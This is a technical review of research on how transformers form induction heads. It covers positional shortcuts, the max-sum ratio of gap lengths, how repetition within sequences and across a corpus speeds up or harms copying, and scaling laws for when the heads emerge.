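An induction head finds the place to copy from by matching tokens. But if repeats always fall at predictable places in the training sequences, a network can find the place by position alone. This positional shortcut can give perfect accuracy in training but fail when the layout changes. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues simplified the trigger task of Bietti and colleagues to find how varied the distances between repeats must be for training to produce an induction head instead.

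### Two ways to reach full accuracy

Each sequence contains the same trigger token t twice. The first trigger comes after ℓ irrelevant tokens, and an output token o follows it. Another ℓ irrelevant tokens come next, then the trigger again, and the network must predict o. With ℓ = 3, a sequence looks like this:

$$x_1\;\,x_2\;\,x_3\;\,t\;\,o\;\,x_4\;\,x_5\;\,x_6\;\,t\;\to\;o$$

Kawata and colleagues drew the trigger, the output and the irrelevant tokens at random for every sequence, so stored word statistics don't help.

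In the example, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. In general, the second trigger is at position T = 2ℓ + 3 and the answer is at (T + 1)/2. A network can therefore match the trigger and copy what followed it, or it can copy the token halfway back to the start. Within every training sequence, the number of irrelevant tokens before each trigger is the same, so both solutions are always right and have the same training accuracy, even if ℓ varies from one sequence to the next.

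Unequal gaps can distinguish an induction head from the positional shortcut. Suppose one irrelevant token comes before the first trigger and five come between the answer and the second trigger. The second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is now at position 3. An induction head still copies the answer, while the shortcut copies an irrelevant token from position 5.

### The max-sum ratio

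Kawata and colleagues measure the variety of gap lengths with what they call the max-sum ratio. If q_ℓ is the proportion of training sequences with gap length ℓ, the ratio is

$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

If every sequence has the same gap length, the largest term is the whole sum, so R is 1. If the lengths 5 to 9 are equally common, the proportions cancel and R is 1/5 divided by (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + 1/9), or about 0.27.

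| Gap lengths, equally common | Max-sum ratio |
|---|---|
| 5 only | 1 |
| 5 to 9 | 0.27 |
| 5 to 14 | 0.17 |
| 50 to 54 | 0.21 |

Widening the range lowers the ratio. Moving the same range to longer gaps also lowers it, because dividing by ℓ gives the shortest gaps the most weight.

For a simplified one-layer transformer, Kawata and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on how R compares with a threshold of order 1/n, where n is the number of different trigger tokens. If R is far enough below the threshold, the network learns the induction head and copies correctly for any two gaps that fit in its context. If R is far enough above it, the shortcut makes the network fail on some sequences with unequal gaps. Ten times as many triggers make the threshold about ten times lower, but the theorem does not give its exact value, so we can't use it to determine whether 0.27 is low enough for,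 say, three triggers.

The theorem holds even with unlimited training data, so adding sequences with the same few gap lengths would not remove the shortcut. By contrast, *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (2024), by Cui, Behrens and colleagues, describes a model whose attention relied on position when it had few training examples and switched to content once it had enough.

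### Why variety weakens the shortcut

The proof tracks how the first training step changes the attention weights. That step links positions to each other, such as 9 to 5 in the example. It also links each trigger token to any position just after the same token, which is what an induction head needs. With one gap length and one trigger token, the two links are equally strong.

When the gap length varies, each length has its own positional link (9 to 5, 11 to 6, 13 to 7 and so on). Only sequences with that gap length strengthen it, whereas every sequence strengthens the same token link. Attention starts out spread evenly over all T tokens, so a sequence adds to its links in proportion to 1/T, which is roughly proportional to 1/ℓ. The strongest positional link is therefore about R times as strong as the token link, or about 27% as strong with gaps of 5 to 9.

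Adding trigger tokens has the opposite effect. With n triggers, each needs its own token link, which only 1/n of the sequences strengthen, but all triggers share the positional links. The strength of the strongest positional link relative to a token link therefore becomes about nR. With ten triggers and gaps of 5 to 9, that positional link would be 2.7 times as strong as any token link.

This is consistent with the slower training that Bietti and colleagues saw with fewer triggers, because each of their sequences contained several triggers. Here each sequence contains only one, so drawing it from a larger set leaves fewer examples of each trigger.

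Kawata and colleagues showed the trained attention weights for a vocabulary of 16 tokens, two of them triggers. After training only with length ℓ = 3, the link from position 9 to position 5 was strong and the trigger links were weak. After training with lengths from 3 to 8, the positional links were spread out and the trigger links dominated.

### Longer gaps and the cheapest mix

Suppose the threshold is exactly 1/n and there are ten triggers. If the gap lengths start at 1 and are equally common, R falls to 1/10 only when the range extends to 12,367. If they start at 10, a range of 10 to 26 is enough. Longer gaps therefore weaken the shortcut far more efficiently than a wider range that includes very short ones.

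However, the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. Kawata and colleagues therefore derived the mix of gap lengths that keeps R at or below 1/n with the least average compute per sequence. Any mix that keeps R this low needs at least n lengths, since the largest of k terms is at least 1/k of their sum. The mix that needs the least compute uses the lengths 1 to n, with each length's share proportional to the length itself, which makes all the terms q_ℓ/ℓ equal. With four triggers, the lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 would make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the sequences. With ten triggers, the average of ℓ² would be 55, compared with 348 for equal proportions of the lengths 10 to 26.

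This calculation is neat but does not yet offer practical guidance. It leaves out how many sequences training requires, and Kawata and colleagues point out that a different measure of cost could give a different answer. It also relies on gaps of 1, 2 and 3, although the proof of the threshold assumes that every gap is at least 4. Kawata and colleagues did not test the mix, since all their training runs used equally common lengths.

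### What happened in training

Kawata and colleagues trained the one-layer network on 8,192 sequences, with shortest and longest gaps between 3 and 15. The test sequences had total lengths that also occurred in training, but they moved the first trigger to make the gaps unequal. Accuracy on these sequences tended to rise as the longest gap increased. With more trigger tokens, the network needed a wider range of gaps to do well, as the theorem predicts.

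The errors also fitted the theory. Networks trained on a narrow range often gave the token at the halfway point, where the answer would be if the gaps were equal. These networks also tended to copy from the answer's position in the shortest training sequences, which have the strongest positional link. Both errors became less common as the range widened.

Kawata and colleagues then trained a three-layer transformer with MLPs in the standard way, updating all the weights together over many steps, with gaps of up to 40 tokens. More varied gaps again improved accuracy on unequal gaps and reduced the positional errors, though more gradually than in the one-layer network.

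This experiment makes it less likely that the effect is an artifact of the simplified theory, but it is weak evidence for an induction head. The experiment used only one trigger token, so a network could succeed by always looking for the token that followed it, without matching the current token to anything. The reported results are accuracies and error rates, not measurements of attention heads. Training also stopped once accuracy on ordinary sequences passed 90%, so the runs don't show which solution would have lasted.

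### A head start for the shortcut

Unlike an ordinary transformer, the one-layer network receives the previous token as part of its input at each position. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) that without this extra input, a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to do the task. An ordinary transformer needs a previous-token head for matching but not for the shortcut, so the theorem about the one-layer network may underestimate how readily ordinary transformers learn the shortcut early in training.

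The theorem also covers only one large training step for each of two weight matrices, first the one that turns attended tokens into predictions and then the one that controls attention. It shows which solution the first steps favour but not whether a network would later stop using the shortcut.

Liao and Liang (2026) found in *Shortcut Before Circuit* that transformers with eight layers and 26 million parameters can abandon the positional shortcut of always copying from the same distance. Their artificial documents consist of four-token statements that assign values to properties of various items. A later statement can replace an earlier value, and at the end the network must give the latest value of one property. The answer's distance from the end depends only on how many statements come after it. With k equally likely distances, a network that uses the shortcut is right at most 1/k of the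 time.

In two runs with three possible distances, accuracy stalled at about 32.5%, just below the limit of 33.3%, and the networks almost always failed a separate test that required matching. The replaced value had appeared only twice in these runs, and four of the five networks trained on such documents never learned to match within the training budget. When it appeared three to 16 times, all 75 networks learned to match and reached at least 99.9% accuracy. They learned abruptly, after about 400 steps with 16 appearances and after an average of 4,200 to 6,100 steps with three. With three appearances, networks generally learned sooner when the range of distances was wider, but not consistently.

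The positional shortcut is usually wrong in Liao and Liang's task, so a large loss remains to drive the network towards matching. In Kawata and colleagues' task, the shortcut is always right, so a network that has learned it fully has hardly any loss left, as after memorisation in Reddy's small networks.

### Distances in ordinary text

Ordinary text is much closer to Liao and Liang's task, because the distance between uses of a word varies. In the online discussions that Altmann and colleagues analysed, the most common distance was under about 20 words for both of the words they plotted, and longer distances became steadily rarer, so no single distance would be right very often. The shortcut is a more plausible problem in templated text such as forms and logs, or in artificial copying data that always repeats items at the same distance.

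The number of triggers is another reason not to apply the threshold directly to language. The proof assumes that this number grows more slowly than the cube root of the vocabulary size, which is about 37 for 50,000 tokens. In language, almost any token can be the A in "A B". If all 50,000 were triggers, a threshold of 1/50,000 would require at least 50,000 different gap lengths, yet induction heads form readily on ordinary text with far shorter contexts. The calculation fails because it assumes a shortcut that is always right, and ordinary text has none.

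How a network represents position also affects which shortcuts it can learn. Kawata and colleagues gave each position its own vector and left other methods for future work. Most current language models use rotary encodings, which make attention depend on the distance between tokens. Singh, Mishra and Raut (*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, 2026) trained one-layer networks on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the token just before the last one. On 48-token sequences, the network with rotary encodings was still right 83% of the time, while one with a learned vector for each position fell to about 7%, close to chance.

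A rotary network could therefore learn the single rule "copy from four places back" and apply it at any position. That rule would solve Kawata and colleagues' task perfectly if ℓ were always 3. If the lengths 5 to 9 were equally common, the best fixed-distance rule would be right only a fifth of the time, so varying the lengths should reduce its accuracy more than that of the halfway rule.

A head that follows a fixed-distance rule could also get a high prefix-matching score without matching any tokens. In the usual test, with 50 random tokens, the correct position is always 49 back, so a head that always attended there would score 1. Such a head is unlikely to form in training on ordinary text, but researchers testing a model trained on repeats at fixed distances would need to vary the length of the test sequence.

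Varied distances may not be enough to teach a rule that works at every distance. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) trained eight-layer networks to copy ten tokens after a delay, with maximum training delays between 5 and 50 tokens. A wider range helped the networks copy at delays they had not seen, but the gain grew more slowly than the range, and accuracy still fell to a floor at long delays. Their task isn't pure induction, because a marker comes after the ten tokens and the network has to work out how far back from the marker to start copying. That may be why variety helped less than the theorem of Kawata and colleagues suggests.

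Even an induction head relies on position, through its previous-token head. In *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026), two-layer networks learned an induction task that no purely positional rule can solve. Their scores on longer sequences still ranged from 0.26 to 0.84, depending on how they represented position. The paper attributes the low scores to encodings of absolute position, the same weakness Wang and Sato found in the trigger task.

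## Repetition within a sequence and across the corpus

In the character experiments, repeating an image within a sequence and repeating it across sequences could have opposite effects. Text can also repeat in both ways. In-context repetition, such as a name that recurs within one passage, gives an induction head something to copy, and it is common in documents such as LaTeX files. A model can memorise text that repeats across samples, such as the same passage in a hundred training documents. This cross-sample repetition has made copying emerge sooner in small artificial tasks but has damaged it in language models, so these results need reconciling.

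### Learning where to look and what to do there

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, designed a task simple enough to calculate how long a network waits before its attention settles on the right token. Each sequence has T tokens, and each token is a random vector of d numbers. Only the last token, x_T, matters. The network must output W\*x_T, where W\* is a fixed matrix, so it has to learn both where to look and how to transform what it finds there. Its output is

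$$y = W\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\,x_t$$

where α_t is the share of attention on position t. In this toy network the shares depend only on position, not on the tokens.

Training starts with attention spread evenly and W at zero. Let w measure how far W has grown towards W\*, and let Δa be the lead that the last position's attention score has over the others. Early in training, the two change at approximately these rates:

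$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\lambda\,(1+\Delta a),\qquad \frac{d\,\Delta a}{dt}=\lambda\,w,\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}\;T}$$

While w is zero, attention doesn't change, because the network can't yet use the relevant token. W therefore has to be learned first, from an average in which that token has a weight of only 1/T, where T is the sequence length. As w grows, attending to the token begins to lower the loss, and the extra attention speeds up the learning of W. The loss stays almost flat for a long time and then drops sharply. W and the attention both change at rates proportional to λ, so the length of the flat period is proportional to √d times T, apart from a logarithmic factor.

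In-context repetition shortens the wait. If the relevant token fills B of the T positions in a sequence, evenly spread attention already gives it a share of B/T, and λ becomes B times as large. In simulations the wait was proportional to T^0.99 B^−0.99 d^0.49, almost exactly as the theory predicts. So a sequence of 512 tokens with four copies of the relevant token is about as hard as one of 128 tokens with a single copy.

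To add cross-sample repetition, Zucchet and colleagues replaced the relevant token with one particular token in a proportion p of the sequences. The network then meets this token so often that it learns the correct output for it long before it has learned the rest of W\*. That is enough to make attention to the last position worthwhile. Since the relevant position is the same in every sequence, the added attention also helps the network learn what to do with all the other tokens. The wait is now proportional to

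$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\;T}{\sqrt{p^2 d+(1-p)^2}}$$

With d = 256, repeating the token in 10% of sequences shortens the wait by a factor of 1.8, and repeating it in half of them shortens the wait by a factor of eight. The same formula implies that repetition in less than about 2/(d + 1) of sequences, or 0.8% in this case, makes the wait slightly longer.

The benefit also appears on test sequences without the repeated token, but it is temporary. After the sharp drop in loss, the network learns the rest of W\* more slowly than it would have otherwise, because fewer of its examples contain other tokens.

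Zucchet and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer on a harder version of the task, in which the relevant token had a random position and an extra feature marked it. The loss again dropped abruptly after a plateau, whose length was proportional to d^1.29 (T/B)^0.80. The fit uses one exponent for the ratio T/B, so it does not test the effects of T and B separately. Cross-sample repetition also shortened the plateau, more so for larger d, but no power law described the results well.

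The exponents depend on the optimiser and on whether the relevant token's position is fixed. In a one-layer transformer, the exponent for sequence length was 1.07 with plain gradient descent and 0.57 with Adam, the most common optimiser for transformers. Fixing the token's position lowered the exponent from 0.58 to about 0.3. The network could then learn to find the token by position alone, which is the shortcut that Kawata and colleagues tried to prevent.

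### A check on associative recall

The regression task involves neither a previous-token head nor token matching, so Zucchet and colleagues repeated the test on associative recall, which a transformer can solve with an induction head. Each sequence lists pairs of tokens and then repeats the first token of one pair, and the network must supply the second. For example, the answer after "F K D M S B D" is M. The pairs change at random from sequence to sequence.

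In a four-layer transformer, the third layer developed attention from each value to the key before it, and the fourth developed attention from the query to the correct value. Both patterns appeared at the same time, as accuracy rose. The table compares how the wait grew in the three settings.

| Network and task | Exponent for sequence length | Wait after doubling the length | Exponent for dimension or vocabulary size |
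|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network, regression | 0.99 | 2.0 times | 0.49 |
| Two-layer transformer, regression | 0.80 | 1.7 times | 1.29 |
| Four-layer transformer, associative recall | 2.25 | 4.8 times | 0.79 |

Both kinds of repetition made recall emerge sooner, even though the test sequences contained neither. Showing the query's pair several times in the context made recall emerge about four times faster, and drawing the query more often from two favoured tokens made it emerge about twice as fast.

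Some of the fourfold gain may come from how the contexts were sampled. Each slot received the query's pair with a probability that gave B copies on average, so some contexts contained none. If the runs with B = 1 also used this procedure, about 37% of their contexts lacked the answer, compared with 2% when B was 4. Raising B would then have increased both the number of copies and the share of sequences in which copying could work. Bratulić and colleagues separated these two properties in the character task.

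Too much repetition harmed performance on the test sequences. If the query's pair appears several times and every other pair once, a network can succeed in training by choosing the most frequent value, without matching the query to its pair. With heavy repetition, accuracy on unrepeated sequences began to rise only late in training. Zucchet and colleagues think this late rise happened because the training data still included a few unrepeated cases.

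In the theory, cross-sample repetition speeds up learning by giving attention an easier first target. But the experiments on transformers mainly measured the wait before learning, which other mechanisms could also shorten. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Less Data, Faster Training*. They found that networks learned several artificial tasks faster when trained repeatedly on a small set of examples than on a larger one. For one task, linear regression from examples in the context, they enlarged the training set in stages. They argue that chance imbalances in a small set make some layers grow faster than others, which then speeds up learning in the rest of the network. As evidence, they report that a small set with random labels sped up learning about as much as one with correct labels, and that adjusting the starting weights or learning rates of individual layers removed much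 of the small set's advantage.

A set with random labels has no correct answers for a network to learn first, so Zucchet and colleagues' explanation cannot cover every case in which repeating examples speeds up learning. In both accounts, early growth in one part of a network strengthens the training signal for another. Nobody has run the random-label test on associative recall, where it would help decide between them.

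### Why a longer context delays the head

Muşat and colleagues derived how context length affects the formation of a complete induction head. Their simplified two-layer transformer sees N items, each followed by its label, and then one of the items again. All items and labels are new in every sequence, so the network can predict the final label only by copying it from earlier in the sequence. Under idealised conditions, the network's weights can change in only 19 independent ways during training, and an induction head needs three of them. When they let the network learn only those three, the head formed at about the same time or slightly sooner.

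The three parts form in a fixed order:

1. The output step forms first, after a time proportional to N. As in the trigger task, the network can learn it while attention is still spread evenly, but the correct label's share of that attention shrinks as N grows.
2. The matching step comes next, after a time proportional to N². It needs each label to hold some trace of its item. Untrained attention in the first layer supplies a faint one, because the label just after an item averages over fewer tokens than any later label does. The trace is proportional to 1/N, and the second layer's own attention is still spread over the whole context, which divides the signal by N again.
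3. Previous-token attention comes last, but soon after matching, because by then it lowers the loss a great deal.

Doubling the number of pairs makes the induction head take about four times as long to form. The proof assumes, among other things, that all weights start at zero and that the query always repeats the last item, but experiments with the simplified network matched its result.

This derivation helps explain the exponent of 2.25 in associative recall. Zucchet and colleagues had guessed that each of the two attention patterns adds to the exponent, and in the simplified transformer each contributes one factor of N. The derivation doesn't explain why Nguyen and Reddy saw only linear growth in a two-layer transformer. Muşat and colleagues also suggest that burstiness may help by shortening the effective context. They did not test this, but it is true in the toy regression network, because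 only the ratio T/B matters there.

Some evidence from language models suggests that attention limits when they learn to copy. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of models with public training snapshots, at sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. For each model, they found the first snapshot that correctly completed a repeated string of digits. They then imposed the attention patterns of up to 16 of its heads on the previous snapshot. This recovered most of the missing ability, so the earlier snapshot could already use the right information once its attention supplied it. The imposed patterns included previous-token and copying patterns. Models of the same size that differed only in their random seeds learned the task at very different times, and some of the smaller ones never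 did.

In ordinary text, however, Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads form earlier with longer contexts, probably because longer contexts there also bring more tokens per update and more repeated pairs.

### Repeated documents in language models

The main evidence that cross-sample repetition harms induction heads comes from *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). Hernandez, Brown and colleagues trained models at Anthropic on 100 billion tokens each. In their main runs, 90% of the tokens came from text that the model saw once, and the other 10% came from a small subset that it saw many times. They kept the 10% fixed and varied the size of the subset, for example from 1% of the training tokens seen 10 times to 0.01% seen 1,000 times. They then measured the loss on separate text that contained none of the repeated subset.

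Repetition did the most damage at intermediate numbers of repeats, and much less when a larger subset was repeated a few times or a tiny one very many times. A model with 800 million parameters that saw 0.1% of the data 100 times performed only about as well as one with 340 to 400 million parameters trained on unique text.

Repeated training data worsened copying more than it worsened overall loss. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, repeated 11 times. They expressed the damage, relative to models trained on unique text, as an equivalent reduction in model size. The table shows the results when only 3% of the training tokens were repeats, at the most harmful number of repeats.

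| Measure | Equivalent reduction in model size |
|---|---|
| Loss on separate text | at most 1.15 times |
| Prefix-matching score | 1.47 times on average |
| Copying the repeated paragraph | up to 3 times |

The prefix-matching result is the only one of the three that measures attention heads, and it is the least certain. The paper elsewhere gives the reduction as a factor of two, and the conversion to model size depends on a straight line fitted to the control models' scores. Repeated data harmed copying disproportionately at every share, but harmed prefix matching disproportionately only at the lower shares.

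The damage is easier to see in individual predictions. When the word "unDursleyish" appeared after several mentions of "Dursley", a two-layer model trained on unique text gave the token "ley" a probability of 68%, while a model trained with 10% repeated tokens gave it 0.4%. In one-layer models, repetition lowered the probability of "ters" after "Pot" from over 97% to under 4% on the last three appearances of "Potters". One-layer models have no induction heads, so repetition must also damage copying in other ways. The paragraph test alone therefore can't show how much of the harm comes from damage to induction heads.

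Later work has confirmed the pattern in overall loss. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) again used 10% repeated tokens, but with more modern models of 34 to 344 million parameters and training lengths matched to model size. Loss was again worst at intermediate numbers of repeats, peaking at 1.0% to 4.2% above the loss without repetition. The peak came at about 1,400 repeats for the smallest model and 155 for the largest. For the largest, the repeated text made up about 0.07% of the training tokens when counted once, close to the 0.1% seen 100 times in the 2022 study. With 155 repeats, that model did only as well as one trained on unique text with two thirds of the compute.

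These results concern the loss on held-out text, so the finding about prefix matching still appears to rest on the 2022 runs. Chudnovsky and colleagues also found a similar peak in a linear regression with duplicated examples, which has no attention. Damage to induction heads is therefore not needed to explain why repetition raises the loss. The damage may be an effect of memorising rather than the reason the models got worse.

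### Why memorising can crowd out copying

Hernandez and colleagues explain the damage with some rough arithmetic. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and one half its size about 2.2. Suppose the larger model memorises the repeated 10% perfectly but becomes as bad as the smaller model on everything else. Its average training loss is then

$$0.9\times 2.2+0.1\times 0=1.98$$

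which is slightly lower than 2.0. Training can therefore favour memorising even at a considerable cost to the rest of the text. They suspect that the cost peaks at intermediate repeats because a large subset seen only a few times is too much to memorise, and a tiny one takes up little of the model's capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) fits this idea, since it reports that performance on new text gets worse as a training set approaches the amount a model can store, then improves again beyond it.

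The arithmetic shows that memorising is worthwhile, but not why copying should suffer most. A lack of reward for copying can't be the main reason. Copying no longer helps a model predict a document it has memorised, but it remains just as useful in the unique text. In the theory that Musat and colleagues published in 2026, memory weakens the signal for an induction head only in proportion to the predictions that memory gets right. If copying is about equally useful in repeated and unique text, memorising 3% of the tokens should leave about 97% of the signal. That reduction is far too small to explain why the model copies only as well as one a third its size.

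Competition for the same parts of the network is a better candidate explanation. In one two-layer model, Hernandez and colleagues thought that the pressure to memorise had led a cruder copying head to replace the induction head. But when they traced how individual heads contributed to the predictions, they couldn't clearly tell whether the induction head had weakened or other heads were interfering with it. They left measuring this competition directly to future work.

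*Memorization Sinks* (2025) gives some reason to think the harm is avoidable. It describes a training method that tries to isolate the memorisation of repeated sequences from the rest of what a model learns. Models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters were trained mostly on web text, plus a small number of repeated children's stories. Repeating the stories improved predictions on new stories of the same kind, but ordinarily trained models also memorised the repeated ones. The new method kept the improvement with less memorisation. These measurements are losses, so they don't show whether induction heads would also benefit.

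### When repetition across the corpus helps

The two sets of results probably differ mostly because different things recur. In associative recall, the two favoured tokens are queried repeatedly, but with a new partner each time. Memorising their old partners is useless, so the network gets extra practice at looking up the same few tokens. In the language-model experiments, whole documents recur word for word, so each token recurs with the same continuation and the model can memorise both. In the pattern "A B … A", cross-sample repetition should therefore help when A recurs with a different B, and harm when A and B recur together often enough for the model to memorise them.

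The character experiments suggest the same thing. Giving each character several possible labels encouraged in-context learning, while showing the same picture with the same label in thousands of sequences discouraged it. But no published experiment compares the two kinds of recurrence in text. An experiment could repeat the same set of documents many times in two training runs, keeping the documents unchanged in one run and renaming the people in them at each repetition in the other. If the explanation is right, induction heads should form sooner in the run with new names and be less damaged by the end.

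Timing may also matter, because Zucchet and colleagues measured how soon recall appeared, whereas Hernandez and colleagues scored copying in finished models. Repeated documents might make induction heads form earlier but leave them weaker at the end of training, in which case both results would be correct for the same data. Prefix-matching scores from snapshots throughout training would show whether this happens, but Hernandez and colleagues do not report them.

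The amount of text that recurs also matters. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* reports that repeating the whole corpus, instead of a small part of it, does almost no harm for up to about four passes. This doesn't contradict the damage from showing a small subset a hundred times, because in four passes each document comes up too few times for a model to memorise much of it.

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) tested in-context repetition on real text in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*. They trained models with about 340 million parameters on educational web pages and, for the last 20% of training, copied passages averaging 64 tokens to later places in the same context, at a rate of 10%. This raised the share of tokens that complete a rare pair seen earlier in the context, from 1.7% to 2.86%. Accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by 10.9 percentage points on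 average, while general language modelling became slightly worse. The 2022 models also received 10% repeated tokens, but the repeats were spread across the corpus, and the models became worse at copying.

The comparison is only suggestive, because the average covers four designs that replace standard attention with a fixed-size memory, and the tests measured recall, not induction heads. Models with standard attention also benefited from training that rewarded recall, but they had learned to copy well from ordinary text alone. Trained without added repetition, one such model correctly predicted 95.4% of the tokens in a repeated passage at a length of 2,048 tokens, while one of the fixed-memory designs predicted 56%. The same training text can therefore contain enough repetition to teach copying to one kind of network but not to another.

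## Language models trained from scratch on natural and artificial text

Ordinary text contains enough repetition to teach a standard transformer to copy. To find out how much is needed, Aoyama and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on data whose repetition they controlled, and scored the attention heads directly. They used web text, then sequences generated from real word-pair statistics, and finally nine artificial languages.

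### Taking repetition out of web text

Most of the models were small versions of GPT-2 with two layers, eight heads per layer and 50 million parameters. Each trained for a single pass over a billion tokens of CC100, a collection of web pages. Aoyama and colleagues recorded the highest prefix-matching score of any head in each of 30 snapshots. They then fitted three connected straight lines to the scores, one each for the flat start, the abrupt rise and the plateau. The emergence point, where the first line meets the second, marks when a head starts to form, regardless of how steeply the score then rises.

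No induction heads formed with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. Some heads in these models scored highly, but only because they had so few tokens to attend to. A simulation of random attention showed that, with a four-token context, a head had to score above 0.72 to count as better than chance. More than 95% of the chunks of web text at these lengths contained no repeated pair, so copying could rarely help. Short contexts alone don't prevent induction, since Lieberum had found that models easily learn it from synthetic sequences with four tokens of context.

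A longer context contains more repeated pairs but also gives the model more tokens per update. To study repetition alone, Aoyama and colleagues fixed the context at 64 tokens and selected chunks so that between 30% and 100% of them contained a repeated pair. Selecting whole chunks kept the grammar intact, but chunks without repeats may also differ from the rest in subject or style.

When 30% of the chunks were repetitive, no induction head formed within the billion tokens. Heads formed at 40% and above, and more repetition gave a steeper rise and a higher final score. The rank correlation between the share of repetitive chunks and the steepness was 0.93. The starting point of the rise did not clearly change with repetition. Its correlation with the share was −0.64, which is not significant with so few models but does not rule out an effect.

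### Predicting the start of the rise

Batch size and context length did move the starting point. In each update, the model adjusts its weights after reading a batch of B sequences of C tokens each. Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of updates before the score begins to rise is roughly

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. With a context of 1,024 tokens and a batch of 16 sequences, the rise should begin after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With a batch of 512, it should begin after only about 780 updates, but those updates cover about 410 million tokens, nine times as many. Doubling the context length likewise cuts the updates by about 35% but raises the number of tokens by about 30%, so whether longer contexts bring earlier heads depends on whether training is measured in updates or tokens.

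The formula can also be written as

$$U\;\propto\;(BC)^{-0.37}\;C^{-0.25}$$

where BC is the number of tokens per update. The researchers attribute the shift in the starting point to tokens per update, but this form leaves a separate benefit for long contexts. If BC stays the same, making the context 16 times as long halves the number of updates. That extra benefit is less certain than the general trend. When Aoyama and colleagues refitted the law to six settings with three random seeds each, the average exponents were −0.47 and −0.59, which would reduce the saving from a half to just over a quarter.

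The table compares the original law with the average starting point in those six settings.

| Batch size | Context length | Updates, predicted | Updates, observed | Tokens, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
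| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

The law predicts the order of magnitude well, with errors of up to about a third in either direction. Aoyama and colleagues fitted it to 35 models, six of them from the Pythia family, with between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Across these models, the correlation between the predicted and observed number of tokens was 0.986. In a stricter test, they fitted the law to four fifths of the models and predicted the number of updates for the rest. These predictions accounted for between 77% and 93% of the variation.

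The starting points are approximate because the researchers saved a snapshot only every 100 million tokens between 100 million and a billion tokens. They interpolated a starting point of 426 million, for example, from snapshots at 400 and 500 million. The final loss was lowest when induction heads emerged after an intermediate number of updates and higher when they emerged much sooner or much later, so an early start isn't a sign of a better model.

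### How frequent and how reliable repeats must be

The share of chunks with a repeated pair says nothing about how often copying would have failed. In the second experiment, Aoyama and colleagues therefore controlled the two quantities introduced at the start, repetition frequency and repetition reliability. They illustrate both with the sequence

$$A\;B\;C\;D\;E\;F\;A\;B\;E\;F$$

Four of the ten tokens repeat earlier ones (the second A, B, E and F), so the frequency is 40%. The second A is again followed by B, and the second E by F. The second B is followed by a different token than the first B was, and the second F by none, so copying works in two of the four cases and the reliability is 50%.

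To generate training data, the researchers measured how often each of 10,000 tokens follows every other in CC100, then sampled 64-token sequences from these statistics. They allowed no repeats in the first half of a sequence. In the second half, they adjusted the sampling so that tokens recurred and earlier pairs repeated at the chosen rates. They then trained 50 two-layer models, each on a different combination of frequency and reliability.

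Induction heads formed only when repeats were both frequent and reliable enough, but reliability mattered more. With a reliability of 10%, no model formed an induction head, however frequent the repeats. With a frequency of 10%, heads formed at every reliability the researchers tried above 10%. A model trained with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30% formed a head, while one trained with a frequency of 30% and a reliability of 10% did not, even though 3% of tokens led to a repeated pair in both cases.

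The earlier formula for the value of a copy predicts this asymmetry. Suppose the weights give B a probability of 1%. A well-tuned head then reduces the loss by 0.78 nats per occasion at a reliability of 30%, and by 0.14 nats at 10%. Multiplying by the frequencies gives 0.078 and 0.043 nats per token, so the reliable repeats reduce the loss almost twice as much.

The same calculation gives 0.13 nats for a frequency of 90% and a reliability of 10%, where no induction head formed either. This may overstate the saving, because the generated pairs follow real pair statistics. Many of the repeated successors are common, and the model's weights may already assign them a probability close to 10%. An earlier "A B" would then add almost no information.

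The researchers summarised the boundary between success and failure with a fitted curve:

$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

The curve requires a reliability of 89% at a frequency of 1%, 37% at 10%, and 16% at 90%. The curve only approximates the results. At a frequency of 10%, for example, a head formed with a reliability of 30%, which is below the curve.

### Why the boundary does not fit real corpora

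Aoyama and colleagues also measured frequency and reliability in four large collections of text. The table gives their figures for the GPT-2 tokeniser, which divides text into tokens. The last column shows the reliability required at each frequency, according to the fitted curve.

| Corpus | Context length | Frequency | Reliability | Required by the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC100 | 64 | 17% | 7% | 30% |
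| CC100 | 1,024 | 46% | 14% | 21% |
| FineWeb | 64 | 21% | 16% | 28% |
| FineWeb | 1,024 | 53% | 29% | 20% |
| Dolma | 64 | 22% | 14% | 28% |
| Dolma | 1,024 | 55% | 30% | 20% |
| The Pile | 64 | 34% | 35% | 23% |
| The Pile | 1,024 | 67% | 54% | 18% |

CC100 falls below the boundary at both lengths, yet the models in the first experiment formed induction heads when trained on it. The boundary therefore can't serve as a threshold for natural text. Part of the mismatch arises because the first half of each generated sequence contains no repeats, so the frequency over the whole sequence is only about half the stated figure. After correcting for this, the reliability required for CC100 at 64 tokens drops to about 23%, which is still three times the measured value.

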